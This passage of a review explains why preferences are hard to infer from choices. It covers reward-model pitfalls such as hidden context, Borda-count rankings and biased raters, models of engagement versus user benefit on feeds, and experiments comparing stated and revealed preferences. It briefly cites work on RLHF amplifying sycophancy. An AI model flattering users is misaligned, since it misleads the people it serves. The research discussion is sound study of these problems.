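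Sugden doubts that there is a consistent set of preferences underneath people's choices. Armstrong and Mindermann's result would hold even if there were, since an observer could not identify them from behaviour alone. The observer needs what they call normative assumptions, meaning assumptions about what people are likely to want or what counts as choosing well that no observation can supply. Several would restore an answer:

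- People choose better options more often than worse ones, so β is positive. This is the usual assumption, and it settles the example of the long and short answers.
- People make particular, known mistakes. Researchers have inferred preferences together with a tendency to overvalue immediate rewards, for instance.
- People learn. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) assumes that a person's estimate of what is good for her gets closer to the truth over time, so that her average error shrinks towards zero.
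- The reasoning behind a choice is evidence too. An observer who knew that the poker player had calculated the odds from her cards would conclude that she wanted the money.

Each assumption can be wrong. The kidney study's participants, for example, may have been getting tired rather than learning. Asking people which of their choices were mistakes doesn't avoid the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann note that people's judgments of their own values change with details as trivial as question order, so a developer still has to assume that the answers are informative.

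The theorem shows that preferences can't be inferred from choices without assumptions, but it doesn't show that reasonable assumptions work badly. People often agree when they judge each other's wishes and mistakes, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Hardly anyone reliably picks the answers they dislike. A more realistic worry is that people choose sensibly in most situations but go wrong in the same direction in a few. A developer who assumes a single positive β for all situations would then mistake those errors for preferences.

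### Options the user never had

A developer who is wrong about which options a user considered can misread her preferences, even if she chose perfectly well among them. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) give an example in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*. A shopper buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging because she didn't notice the cheaper, larger pack beside it. A robot that assumes she considered both will conclude that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

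Similarly, suppose a user sees two long answers and picks one, but the developer's records wrongly show the other as short. Her choice is no evidence about whether she prefers long answers, since both were long. The probability that she does should stay at 0.5, but the developer, using β = 1, would raise it to 0.73 after one such choice and to more than 0.99 after five.

Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in small grid worlds, where a robot learned to cross terrain containing lava by watching a simulated person. They sorted the errors into five classes, according to how the real and assumed choice sets overlapped and whether the best option was really available to the person. They ran 24 trials of each class and measured how much worse the robot did than it would have with the right choice set. The median loss was zero in every class, because the error often wasn't big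 enough to change the robot's plans.

One class was much worse than the others, with an average loss of 2.06 against 0.23 or less in the two classes most like it. In this class, the robot wrongly assumed that the best option was available and left out some options that the person had. Her choice could then be the worst option in the set the robot assumed, and the robot would infer the opposite of what she wanted. The same error occurs when a user who prefers short answers chooses between two long ones, and the developer mistakes the one she rejected for a short answer.

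Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a choice set that is too large rather than too small. In the example, a developer who assumed the user chose from the two long answers and a short one would raise "prefers long" to 0.67 instead of 0.73, which is better but still wrong.

A log of what the feed displayed is incomplete evidence of the options a user considered, since the user may not have noticed everything. The options themselves can also be too narrow. If an assistant writes only long answers, its users can only compare long answers with each other, so their choices can't show that they want short ones, even if the developer records every option correctly.

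### When the data mix different people and criteria

A reward model usually learns from many people's judgments without information about who made each one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call anything that affects a judgment but is missing from the reward model's input "hidden context". This includes the rater's identity, the criterion she was applying and any lapse in her reasoning.

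Their example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college in the United States. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is for low-income students. Suppose that 80% of users have high incomes and find the information a slight nuisance, worth −1 to each of them, and that it is worth +20 to each of the other 20%. Showing it to everyone would be worth 3.2 per user on average. But users prefer other content in 80% of the comparisons, so the reward model scores the grant information lower.

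With two options, the reward model ranks the majority's choice first. With more than two, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that it ranks options by Borda count, provided that developers collect comparisons evenly across all pairs. Borda count is a voting rule, and here it amounts to the share of its comparisons that an option wins. The resulting ranking can go against the majority. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer a short answer, then a long one, then a rambling one, while the other 40% prefer the long answer, then the rambling one, then the short one. The long answer wins 70% of its comparisons and the short answer wins 60%, so the model ranks the long answer first even though most raters prefer the short one.

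| Answer | Wins against short | Wins against long | Wins against rambling | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Long | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Rambling | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The long answer gets the highest score, although most raters prefer the short one. The fitted Bradley-Terry scores imply that 58% of raters would choose long over short, but 40% would. If the developer had left out the rambling answer, which nobody likes best, the short answer would have come first. So the ranking of two answers can depend on which other answers are in the dataset. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs a similar case with four answers, in which the fitted scores favour one pair of answers although the raters' true preferences lean towards the other.

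Sometimes no set of scores can fit the pooled data, even though every rater is consistent. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes three people comparing three answers, where a majority prefers the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Sorting the raters into groups with similar tastes would help, but *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that developers can't identify such groups from pairwise comparisons alone. They would need raters to rank three or more answers at a time.

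Siththaranjan and colleagues also found that none of this matters if hidden context makes people's valuations vary in the same way for every answer. The reward model then ranks answers in the same order as their average value to users. This condition might roughly hold for small differences in taste, but it doesn't hold for the Pell Grant, which matters far more to some users than to others. They also prove that no method can always recover average value from comparisons that follow each person's preferences exactly, because such comparisons never show how much anyone cares.

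Noisy choices do carry some information about how much people care, since people make more mistakes when the options are close. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much value developers can still lose if each user follows a Bradley-Terry rule of her own. They define distortion as the best average value that a model could have given its users, divided by the average value it does give them. If each user supplies one comparison and values every answer between 0 and 1, then for any training method there is some population of users for which the distortion is at least

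(β / 2) × (1 + exp(−β)) / (1 − exp(−β))

At β = 3 this comes to 1.66, so users in that population get at most about 60% of the value they could have had. The limit gets worse as β rises, because a very reliable user picks her favourite whether she cares a lot or a little, so her choice reveals less about how much she cares.

RLHF can do much worse than this limit. Developers usually restrict how far the trained model can move from the original, and under that restriction RLHF's worst-case distortion grows exponentially with β. An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, aims for a model that no rival would beat in a head-to-head vote, and it comes close to the best possible guarantee. All of these figures are for the worst possible population of users, and ordinary users may be much easier to serve.

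### How much these errors matter in practice

Developers have built useful assistants, including InstructGPT, with the Bradley-Terry rule, so the rule must be accurate enough to pick up broad differences in quality. It is harder to tell how well it works when raters disagree or make the same mistake.

Siththaranjan and colleagues tested hidden context on a public dataset from Anthropic. Raters had picked the more helpful answer in half of the comparisons and the less harmful one in the other half, but the reward model's training data did not include which criterion they had used. The researchers then tested reward models on pairs of answers to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful help. A reward model trained only on the harmlessness data scored the harmful answer higher in 3.7% of cases, compared with 25.1% for one trained on the combined data.

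Their remedy is to have the reward model learn a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. The range is wide when the raters' criteria conflict. Ranking answers by the bottom of the range cut the rate of harmful choices to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. This works for safety because a developer has reason to be cautious about an answer that some raters consider harmful. It offers less guidance when half the users want short answers and half want long ones.

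*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) studied raters who all tend to make the same mistake. One example is a puzzle about Linda, a former philosophy student who cared about social justice. Most people say Linda is more likely to be a bank teller and a feminist than to be a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues took about 29,000 test questions covering 29 such biases and paired the correct answer to each with the answer a biased person would give. They then simulated raters who preferred the biased answer three times out of four.

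A language model trained on these labels with β fixed at 1 gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, down from 42.4% before training. A quarter of the labels were correct, but the biased answers got higher scores, and reinforcement learning pushed the model towards whatever scored highest. Other fixed values of β did no better. Lowering β for every comparison changes the gaps between scores but not which answer scores higher.

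Horter and colleagues then let β vary. A second language model estimated the probability, *D*, that each choice reflected a bias, and the training used

β = 1 / (1 + exp(−*k* × (θ − *D*)))

where θ sets how suspicious a choice must be before it loses weight, and *k* sets how sharply the weight falls. With this change the trained model was right 67.6% of the time. When half of the labels were biased instead of three quarters, the figures were 47.9% with a fixed β and 82.7% with a variable one.

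The improvement depended on how well the judge recognised each bias. Accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases it recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most one point for the four it recognised less than 55% of the time. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, the judge supplies the normative assumption. Relying on the judge for this is fairly safe with the Linda puzzle, which has a right answer. But if a judge called a user's taste for long answers a bias, nobody could check that in the same way, and Horter and colleagues acknowledge the risk of paternalism. Their raters were also simulated, so the study shows how much damage consistent errors can do but not how common they are.

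Other developers keep the Bradley-Terry rule and clean the data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) accepts that human preferences are often inconsistent and uses the rule as a "smooth surrogate" for them. Its developers repeatedly train a reward model, find the comparisons it gets wrong or is unsure about, and look for similar examples to add. Labels that people and language models produced together reached 93% agreement on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for people alone. Higher agreement is clearly good for objective questions but less clearly so for subjective ones, because some of the disagreement may have come from people who want different things.

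Researchers can also change how people answer so that their answers fit the rule better. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) taught participants a driving game in which each move lost them a point, each coin earned one point and reaching the goal earned 50. Participants then chose between pairs of short drives. Most RLHF methods assume that people prefer the drive with more points, but people may instead prefer the one with better decisions, such as heading straight for the goal.

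When the screen displayed the points each drive collected, participants' choices fitted the points rule better than a control group's did. When it displayed how far each drive fell short of the best possible play, their choices fitted the decisions rule better. Teaching people either rule beforehand also made their choices fit that rule better, at least within the same game. In a different game, only people taught the points rule still followed their rule more closely than the control group did. Rewording the question had weaker effects, which were significant only in some settings.

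All participants had learned the same scoring system, so these differences came from how the researchers asked, not from what the participants were trying to achieve. A developer who treats comparisons as direct evidence of what people want will mistake such effects of the interface for preferences. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think the distinction between points and decisions largely disappears when raters judge a single chatbot answer. They expect it to matter more when people judge a long series of actions, such as those an AI agent takes to carry out a task.

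## Formal models of why more use can mean less benefit

Horter and colleagues' simulated raters tended to make the same mistake, and fixing β at any single value did not help. Feed users may also err consistently, by staying longer than they meant to. Their mistakes then increase engagement, and a platform that treats engagement as preference will show them more of whatever kept them there.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform that infers what users want from how much they use it to a party host whose guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or she may be hoping that the host will put them out of reach. If she had emptied a bowl of salad, the host could safely refill it. They assume that the platform, like the host, only wants to please, so any harm in their model comes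 from misreading users and not from pursuing advertising revenue.

### A session with two decision-makers

In the model, a user looks at items one after another. An impulsive "system 1" reacts to the item in front of her, while a forward-looking "system 2" weighs up the whole visit. The names come from psychology, but the model needs only four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
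- *W* is the value of what she could do elsewhere in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that system 2 still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's span.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to system 1, so that she moves on to the next one without deciding to. They call this moreishness.

A session has two phases. System 2 wants to be there for 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and gains *v* − *W* from each. After that it gets nothing more from the content, but she can leave only when an item fails to appeal to system 1. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, and each costs her *W*, the value of what she could have been doing instead. So

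expected length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

expected net benefit = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *W* × *p*/(1 − *p*)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app. It can predict how system 1 will behave, so the user doesn't open the app if the expected net benefit is negative.

Suppose that *v* = 1.5 and *W* = 1. The table shows what happens as the platform changes its content.

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Net benefit |
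|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 1.5 |
| More moreish | 0.7 | 0.8 | 7.3 | 0.17 |
| More moreish still | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0 (8 if she came) | 0 (−0.5 if she came) |
| Slightly longer span | 0.5 | 0.84 | 7.3 | 2.13 |
| Much longer span | 0.5 | 0.9 | 11 | 4 |

Raising *p* to 0.7 and raising *q* to 0.84 both lengthen the average session from 6 items to 7.3. An A/B test, which compares two versions of a product on randomly assigned users, would show the same gain for both. But the first change removes almost all of the user's benefit, while the second increases it by about 40%. A platform relying on the test could therefore choose either, even if its only aim were to please her.

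If the platform raises *p* further, sessions lengthen until *p* reaches about 0.71, where they average 7.5 items and she gains nothing from them. If *p* goes any higher, she quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises session length always gives the user zero net benefit. This could explain why some very heavy users suddenly delete their accounts.

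### The content manifold

A platform controls *p*, *q* and *v* only indirectly, by choosing features such as topic, length and format. Each choice produces some combination of the three, and Kleinberg and colleagues call the set of combinations a platform can reach its content manifold. The shape of this set determines whether engagement is a good guide to benefit.

Content that appeals to system 1 is often more enjoyable for system 2 as well. Suppose that *q* stays at 0.8 and *v* rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 1.5 + *p*. At *p* = 0 the user watches 5 items and gains 2.5. Her benefit peaks at about 4.0, when *p* is 0.55 and she watches 6.2 items. If the platform keeps raising *p* to lengthen sessions, it will reach *p* = 0.87, where she watches 11.9 items and gains nothing. Engagement is therefore a good guide to her benefit only until *p* reaches 0.55.

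More engagement can mean less benefit even when system 1 plays no part. With *p* = 0, a user shown content with *v* = 2 and *q* = 0.5 consumes 2 items and gets a benefit of 2. If the content has *v* = 1.2 and *q* = 0.8, she consumes 5 items and gets a benefit of only 1. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos when one short video would have been enough. An assistant that spread an answer over five messages would be similar. They prove that whenever maximising engagement gives the user less benefit than she could have had, the chosen content either is more moreish than the content that is best for her or has a longer span and a lower value. If no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable, maximising engagement works nearly as well as maximising benefit.

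The number of options on the screen also matters. In an extended version of the model, the user picks her next video from several thumbnails, any of which can trigger system 1. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, a screen with ten thumbnails has a 65% chance. More thumbnails also give system 2 a better selection, so she benefits from some choice, but a platform that maximises engagement will usually show more options than is best for her. The opposite can also happen, because a user who is wary of getting drawn in may become pickier and leave sooner.

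### What other data would show

Session lengths alone don't reveal which part of the manifold a platform is on. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest several other sources of evidence.

The simplest test is to survey users after a session and check whether changes that raise engagement also raise satisfaction. A platform can also compare long and short sessions under the same version of the product. As sessions get longer, satisfaction eventually falls if *p* is greater than *q* and eventually rises if *q* is greater. This comparison can mislead. In the example with *p* = 0.7 and *q* = 0.8, sessions of 8 items leave the user about 0.2 worse off on average, but sessions of 20 items leave her about 1.7 better off, because a session that long usually means that system 2 stayed interested. The longest sessions would look beneficial even though the extra moreishness had removed nearly all of her average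 benefit.

Platforms could also ask people how much time they want to spend and compare the answer with the time they actually spend. In the original example, the user wants to watch 5 items and watches 6. The number of extra items equals *p*/(1 − *p*), so one extra item gives *p* = 0.5. Regretted time is useful to measure but a poor target, because it is also zero for people who never visit.

Some behavioural data also helps. When content becomes more moreish, the users with the best alternatives leave first, so longer sessions among fewer active users are a warning sign. Return visits are informative too, because system 2 decides whether to come back. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that Pinterest now derives training rewards from what users do later. A platform can also suggest a break. Users who still want more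 will carry on, while those kept there only by system 1 may well leave. If autoplay increases viewing of celebrity gossip much more than viewing of science videos, the gossip is probably more moreish.

All of these inferences depend on the model being roughly right. It assumes that users can predict how much they will gain from a visit and that their tastes stay the same however much they watch, so it leaves out habit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports severe addiction patterns in large-scale data from short-video users. If past viewing makes people want more, they may quit much later than the model predicts, or not at all.

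### Recommending something she will actually watch

In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) explain why, when clicks reflect temptation, recommending whatever is best for the user often doesn't fix the problem. One of them once ordered *Lawrence of Arabia*, which runs for nearly four hours, from a DVD rental service, returned it unwatched four months later, and eventually saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

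In their model, each item has an enrichment, meaning its real value to the user, and a temptation, meaning its immediate appeal. She picks the option with the highest

choice score = λ × enrichment + (1 − λ) × temptation

where λ is the weight she gives to enrichment when choosing. Her options include whatever she could be doing off the platform. The table uses invented values and λ = 0.25.

| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Choice score |
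|---|---|---|---|
| Documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Popular science show | 5 | 6 | 5.75 |
| Cat videos | 2 | 9 | 7.25 |
| Off the platform: online gambling | 1 | 6 | 4.75 |
| Off the platform: studying for an exam | 9 | 2 | 3.75 |

If the alternative is gambling, recommending the documentary is useless, because she will gamble anyway and get 1. The science show would hold her attention and give her 5. Adding cat videos alongside it would make her worse off, since she would pick them and get 2. In most models of recommendation, by contrast, an extra option does no harm, because the user can ignore it. If the alternative is studying, the documentary is the best recommendation of the three, because it is the only one she would turn down to study.

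Anwar and colleagues' recommender calculates, for each item, how likely the user is to choose it over her alternative, and then the average enrichment she would get. It recommends the item with the highest average. They prove that applying this rule one round at a time is optimal over many rounds, provided the platform knows everything except her current alternative.

Real platforms know much less. To estimate enrichment and temptation separately, Anwar and colleagues combine choices with ratings and assume that people give more weight to enrichment when they rate than when they choose. The assumption is plausible when someone rates a film the next day, but more doubtful when they rate a flattering answer immediately. The platform also needs to know how enriching people's alternatives are on average, which it could perhaps learn from short surveys.

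In simulations with 1,000 users and 250 items, the method beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, pure enrichment or pure temptation. When the platform's content was better for users than their alternatives, the click-based recommender did better than the ratings-based one because it kept people away from something worse. The method also did best in a test built on film ratings from the MovieLens website. But MovieLens doesn't record which films people saw and passed over, so Anwar and colleagues simulated those choices, and they treated the ratings as pure enrichment. Both tests therefore show that the method works if people behave as the model assumes, but neither tests whether people actually behave that way.

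*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (Uğurel and Yabe, 2026) applies similar reasoning to outings, where a bad recommendation also wastes the user's journey. Its system suggests a place only if the benefit of going is likely enough to outweigh the burden of travel. Otherwise it can make no suggestion and let the user choose.

### Users who train the algorithm

The users in these models react to what they see without trying to influence what comes next, but many real users know that their clicks shape their feed. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, call a user naive if she does whatever gives her the most benefit from the current item, and strategic if she maximises her total benefit over many items, given how she thinks the algorithm works.

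Suppose a user would get 3 units of enjoyment from watching a cat video. She believes that watching it will fill her next ten recommendations with cat videos worth 1 each, and that skipping it will bring a mixture of videos worth 2 each. She therefore expects a total of 3 + 10 = 13 from watching and 20 from skipping, so she skips a video she would have enjoyed. A developer who applied the Boltzmann rule to the video alone would conclude that she dislikes cat videos. To interpret the skip correctly, the developer would have to include in each option's value the recommendations the user expects to follow it, even if her expectations are wrong.

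Cen and colleagues tested for this with 750 people and a music player they had built. They told half the participants that they would receive personalised recommendations at the end, and told the other half only that the data would help to learn people's musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned, then listened again. Those who read that it mainly used likes and dislikes pressed those buttons 1.9 times as often as those who read that it mainly used listening time. Expecting recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure.

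In a survey afterwards, nearly half of the participants said that they did such things on real platforms. Some ignored content they liked to avoid getting too much of it, and others used private browsing or kept separate accounts for different moods. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) takes the opposite view, that most users mostly pick what they prefer. The experiment drew participants' attention to the algorithm, so it probably overstates how often people think about the algorithm while scrolling, but the survey answers suggest that the behaviour is fairly common.

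Strategic behaviour sometimes helps the platform. *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (2023) describes a simplified case in which a user avoids clicking on a few comedy videos she likes, because the clicks would mislead the algorithm about her wider tastes. Both she and the platform end up better off. Strategic behaviour becomes a problem when the platform changes its algorithm. The platform's logs record how people behaved under the old algorithm, and the same people may behave differently under the new one even if their tastes haven't changed.

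### The effort of steering

*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who wants to train her feed but also has to resist it. System 2 decides whether to engage with an item, system 1 decides for how long, and the algorithm maximises total engagement. One example is a person who wants calm music while working but is a fan of a singer whose songs are engaging and distracting. Another is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode that prolongs conversations and delays progress.

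Say the tempting item is worth *r*(a) to her and the better item is worth *r*(b). If enough other users really do prefer the tempting item, the algorithm will show it by default. She can refuse it, which earns her nothing now but reveals what kind of user she is. Refusing pays off only if she looks ahead by more than

*r*(b) / (*r*(b) − *r*(a))

steps. If the better item is worth 10 and the tempting one 5, she needs to look more than 2 steps ahead. If the tempting one is worth 8 she needs more than 5, and if it is worth 9 she needs more than 10. Steering is therefore hardest when the tempting content is nearly as good as the alternative. A user who doesn't look far enough ahead accepts whatever the algorithm offers, and her log looks exactly like that of someone who prefers it.

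Shirali finds that a small signal that takes a little effort to send makes it easier for users to steer the algorithm. Suppose that the tempting item is worth 8 and holds a user for twice as long as the better one, and that she can press a button to show that she doesn't want more of it, which lowers her payoff by 1. The horizon she needs falls from 5 steps to 3.5, because the button lets her tell the algorithm what she wants without refusing every tempting item. Many platforms already have a "not interested" button, but Cunningham and colleagues find that at most a few percent of users touch most ranking controls, which suggests that few people would benefit. Shirali's results are also purely theoretical, and assume that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm knows how each kind of user behaves.

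### If system 2 is not the real self

Kleinberg and colleagues state that they treat system 2's preferences as the user's "actual" preferences. The main objection is that nothing in the user's behaviour justifies this choice. The model assigns no value to each item she watches automatically. If each one gave her pleasure worth 1, the same as her alternative, her benefit in the worked example would stay at 2.5 however high *p* went, and longer sessions would do her no harm.

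Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that their objection to the idea of an inner rational agent also applies to system 2, which probably evolved later than system 1 and may mainly assist it. Planning ahead does not guarantee consistent preferences either. In an experiment they cite, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Philosophers and economists still disagree about whether correcting people's preferences requires an inner rational self, and *The econ within or the econ above* argues that it does not.

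Anwar and colleagues avoid taking a side by letting enrichment stand for whatever the user wants to optimise. This makes their model more widely usable, but a developer who applies it still has to decide what to measure as enrichment.

Infante and colleagues accept that a two-system model may suit someone who keeps trying and failing to give up a drug. Some users of feeds seem to be in a milder version of this position. Designers have built hundreds of tools that help people limit their own use, and *SwitchTube* (2026) describes these as a way for people to bind a future self they don't trust. When someone installs a blocker and later tries to get around it, her own choices show the conflict, so an outsider doesn't have to assume it.

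The central result about data doesn't depend on which system is the real self. Different combinations of *p* and *q* produce the same average session length, so researchers can't tell from that average which one a platform has changed. The predictions about behaviour also hold without any view about welfare. If a change makes sessions longer while people visit less often, leave when offered a break and install more blockers, the extra items are making visits worse by the standard people use when deciding whether to visit. Field experiments can test whether real feeds show this pattern.

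An analyst who doesn't choose between the two selves still can't call the longer sessions an improvement. Someone might choose in the morning to block an app, but stay on it once she is scrolling. The method in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) doesn't rank staying above leaving for her unless there is a reason to discard one of those choices. A platform that counts her extra hour as a benefit is therefore also choosing between her two selves.

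## Experiments comparing what the same people say, choose and rate

The models in the last section depend on quantities that a viewing log doesn't contain, such as whether a user still wants to be watching. Researchers can learn more by collecting two or more kinds of data from the same people and testing how well one kind predicts another. This compares each person with herself, so differences between groups of people can't explain a gap between what they say and what they choose. But the researcher has to use one kind of data as the standard. Scoring written preferences by how well they predict choices, for example, assumes that the choices are correct.

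### Why self-reports go wrong

People can exaggerate what they would pay for a product in a survey because they don't have to spend the money. Economists call the resulting error hypothetical bias. Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies that compared what people said they would pay with what they would really pay. One way to measure the real figure is to have a participant name her highest price and then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than hers, she has to buy the product at the drawn price. She does best to name her true maximum, because a higher figure could force her to overpay and a lower one could stop her from buying at a price she would accept.

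Hypothetical answers about price were 21% too high on average. The bias was larger for expensive products and for specialty goods. It was also about 10 percentage points larger when researchers inferred a price from choices between imaginary products than when they asked people for a price directly, although marketing textbooks recommend the indirect method. Choices without real consequences are therefore not necessarily more accurate than statements.

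If people exaggerate what they would pay by the same percentage for every product, the products stay in the right order, but uneven exaggeration might change it. Suppose a shopper would actually pay $100 for a kettle and $90 for a handmade knife. If she overstates the kettle by 10% and the knife by 30%, a survey will record $110 for the kettle and $117 for the knife. Feeds could have a similar problem if users say they want more documentaries without considering the time it would take to watch them.

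A second problem is that people answer questions on which they have no settled view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that, on several issues, people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly correlated. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that people also lack settled views in some cases when they rate AI answers. One of its sources is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), which links the stated preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries to their ratings of answers from 21 language models.

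Ghafouri and colleagues found 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges in PRISM, each pair rated by the same participant. The two scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of the pairs. In 44 cases, the prompt, the answer and the model were exactly the same. One participant wrote "Hello" on three occasions, got the same short greeting and offer of help each time, and scored it 10, 50 and 100. The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to the rater having no real preference, and 14 to the rater forming one on the spot. For example, someone gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These explanations are the researchers' judgments, based on the content of the exchanges. The scores in the other 80% of pairs were fairly close, so most ratings seem to carry some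 information.

Inconsistent ratings can shift the overall result instead of cancelling out. In a second dataset, in which 100 people scored how harmful prompts were, the less consistent half gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether a reward model trained on the remaining ratings would be better. Checking each rater's consistency also does not show whether raters are judging different things, as when one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean comforting.

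People also have limited insight into why they like things. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reviews several decades of research on this. In 1977 the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson argued that when people explain a judgment, they often rely on a plausible theory of what should have influenced them. The explanation is accurate if the theory happens to be right. In a later experiment, people gave reasons for choices they had not made. A user who says she preferred an answer because it was more accurate may therefore be sincere but wrong about what swayed her.

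### Written instructions against a record of choices

These problems matter more when an AI agent acts on a person's behalf. A traveller who tells an agent to buy the cheapest flight to Washington may get one with a very long layover, which she would have ruled out if she had thought of it. The agent might have chosen better from her past bookings. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, tested this with choices between lotteries, where people differ mainly in how much risk they will accept.

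They analysed data from 267 American adults, leaving out people who had pasted text into their instructions or written nothing informative. The experiment had three steps:

1. Each participant chose between two lotteries 13 times. Two of the problems were easy, five were hard, and six were of a type that often leads people to choose inconsistently.
2. She wrote instructions for an AI agent that would face similar problems on her behalf. She could look back at her choices as she wrote, and had to spend at least a minute on it.
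3. She made 13 new choices herself. She did not know that the researchers would compare them with the agents' predictions.

Ellis and Huang then gave one copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 the participant's first 13 choices and gave another copy her instructions. Each copy had to predict her new choices. Participants had a reason to take every step seriously, because their bonus could depend on a choice by either copy or on one of their own.

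| What the agent or model had to go on | New choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the participant | 65% |
| Two of her choices on easy problems | 68% |
| Her written instructions | 71% |
| A description that Claude wrote from her 13 choices | 73% |
| Her 13 choices | 74% |
| A standard economic model fitted to her 13 choices | 75% |

The choices predicted better than the instructions by a small but statistically clear margin, less than half a question out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the participant already got 65% right, since many people choose alike. Two choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the hard problems or from those that often produce inconsistent choices. Two choices from easy problems were not enough, because nearly everyone answers those the same way and the answers reveal little about the person.

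Ellis and Huang conclude that the instructions did worse mainly because people struggled to put their preferences into words. When Claude turned each participant's choices into a written description, an agent using that description did about as well as one using the choices themselves. Claude's descriptions were more than six times as long as people's instructions and used the words "expected" and "value" about seven times as often. This shows that a written description can convey the information, but not that people could write one unaided, because Claude worked from their choices. The result also depended on which model wrote the descriptions. Those by GPT-5.4 gave 71%, no better than people's own instructions, but GPT-5.4 reached 74% when it used Claude's descriptions.

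The scoring method favours choice data here. The 13 choices and the 13 answers that the agents had to predict came from the same task, so any habit or bias in the first set would probably recur in the second, and an agent that reproduced it would score well. An agent that follows instructions describing how a participant would like to choose loses points wherever she chose differently.

This matters most for the participants for whom choice data had the largest advantage over instructions. Suppose someone prefers a sure $10 to an 80% chance of $15, but prefers a 20% chance of $15 to a 25% chance of $10. The second problem is the first with both chances cut to a quarter, so under standard rational choice theory her preference should not switch. Among participants who had no such inconsistencies, choices and instructions predicted about equally well. With each additional inconsistency, accuracy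 fell by 4.1 percentage points for instructions and by 2.6 for choices. Ellis and Huang suggest that people with more inconsistencies have more complicated preferences, which are harder to describe. But some of them might want to change an answer if someone pointed out the conflict. In that case, instructions that stated one consistent rule would still get a lower accuracy score, even though they might be closer to the person's considered interests.

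For 46% of participants, earlier choices predicted new ones better than instructions did. Instructions predicted better for 28%, and the rest tied. Participants couldn't tell which group they were in. Before making the new choices, each decided whether an agent should use their earlier choices or their instructions. Among those for whom it made a difference, 56% picked the better option, which is not reliably more than the 50% expected by chance. Most of them picked the agent they expected to do at least as well, but their expectations were often wrong. Letting users decide whether an assistant should follow their settings or learn from their history may therefore not get them the more accurate option.

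Products often have both a user's choices and her instructions, and the model has to resolve any conflict between them. Ellis and Huang gave an agent both kinds of data about a participant. Where the two led to different predictions, Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 49%. Two assistants with the same information about a user could therefore treat her differently. Ellis and Huang think the difference may come from how the two companies train their models, but they did not test this.

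### Readers' tastes

Pieces of writing differ in many more ways than lotteries, which vary in only a few ways that a model can calculate. In *LiteraryTaste*, Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people about their reading habits and tastes, then had each choose between two short passages 100 times. The researchers call these choices revealed preferences, though a judgment of a particular text is closer to feedback.

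Chung and colleagues trained a language model on 90 of a reader's choices, and it correctly predicted 75.8% of the other ten. The best method based on survey answers and demographic details got only about 63%. The comparison probably exaggerates the gap, because they kept the version of the language model that did best on the test itself, and with only ten choices to predict in each test, luck could add a lot to the score. A simpler model that was not selected this way got about 62% from the reader's own choices, no better than the survey-based method. Survey answers were little help in predicting which passage a reader would pick, but the advantage of having her past choices depends heavily on the method used to learn from them.

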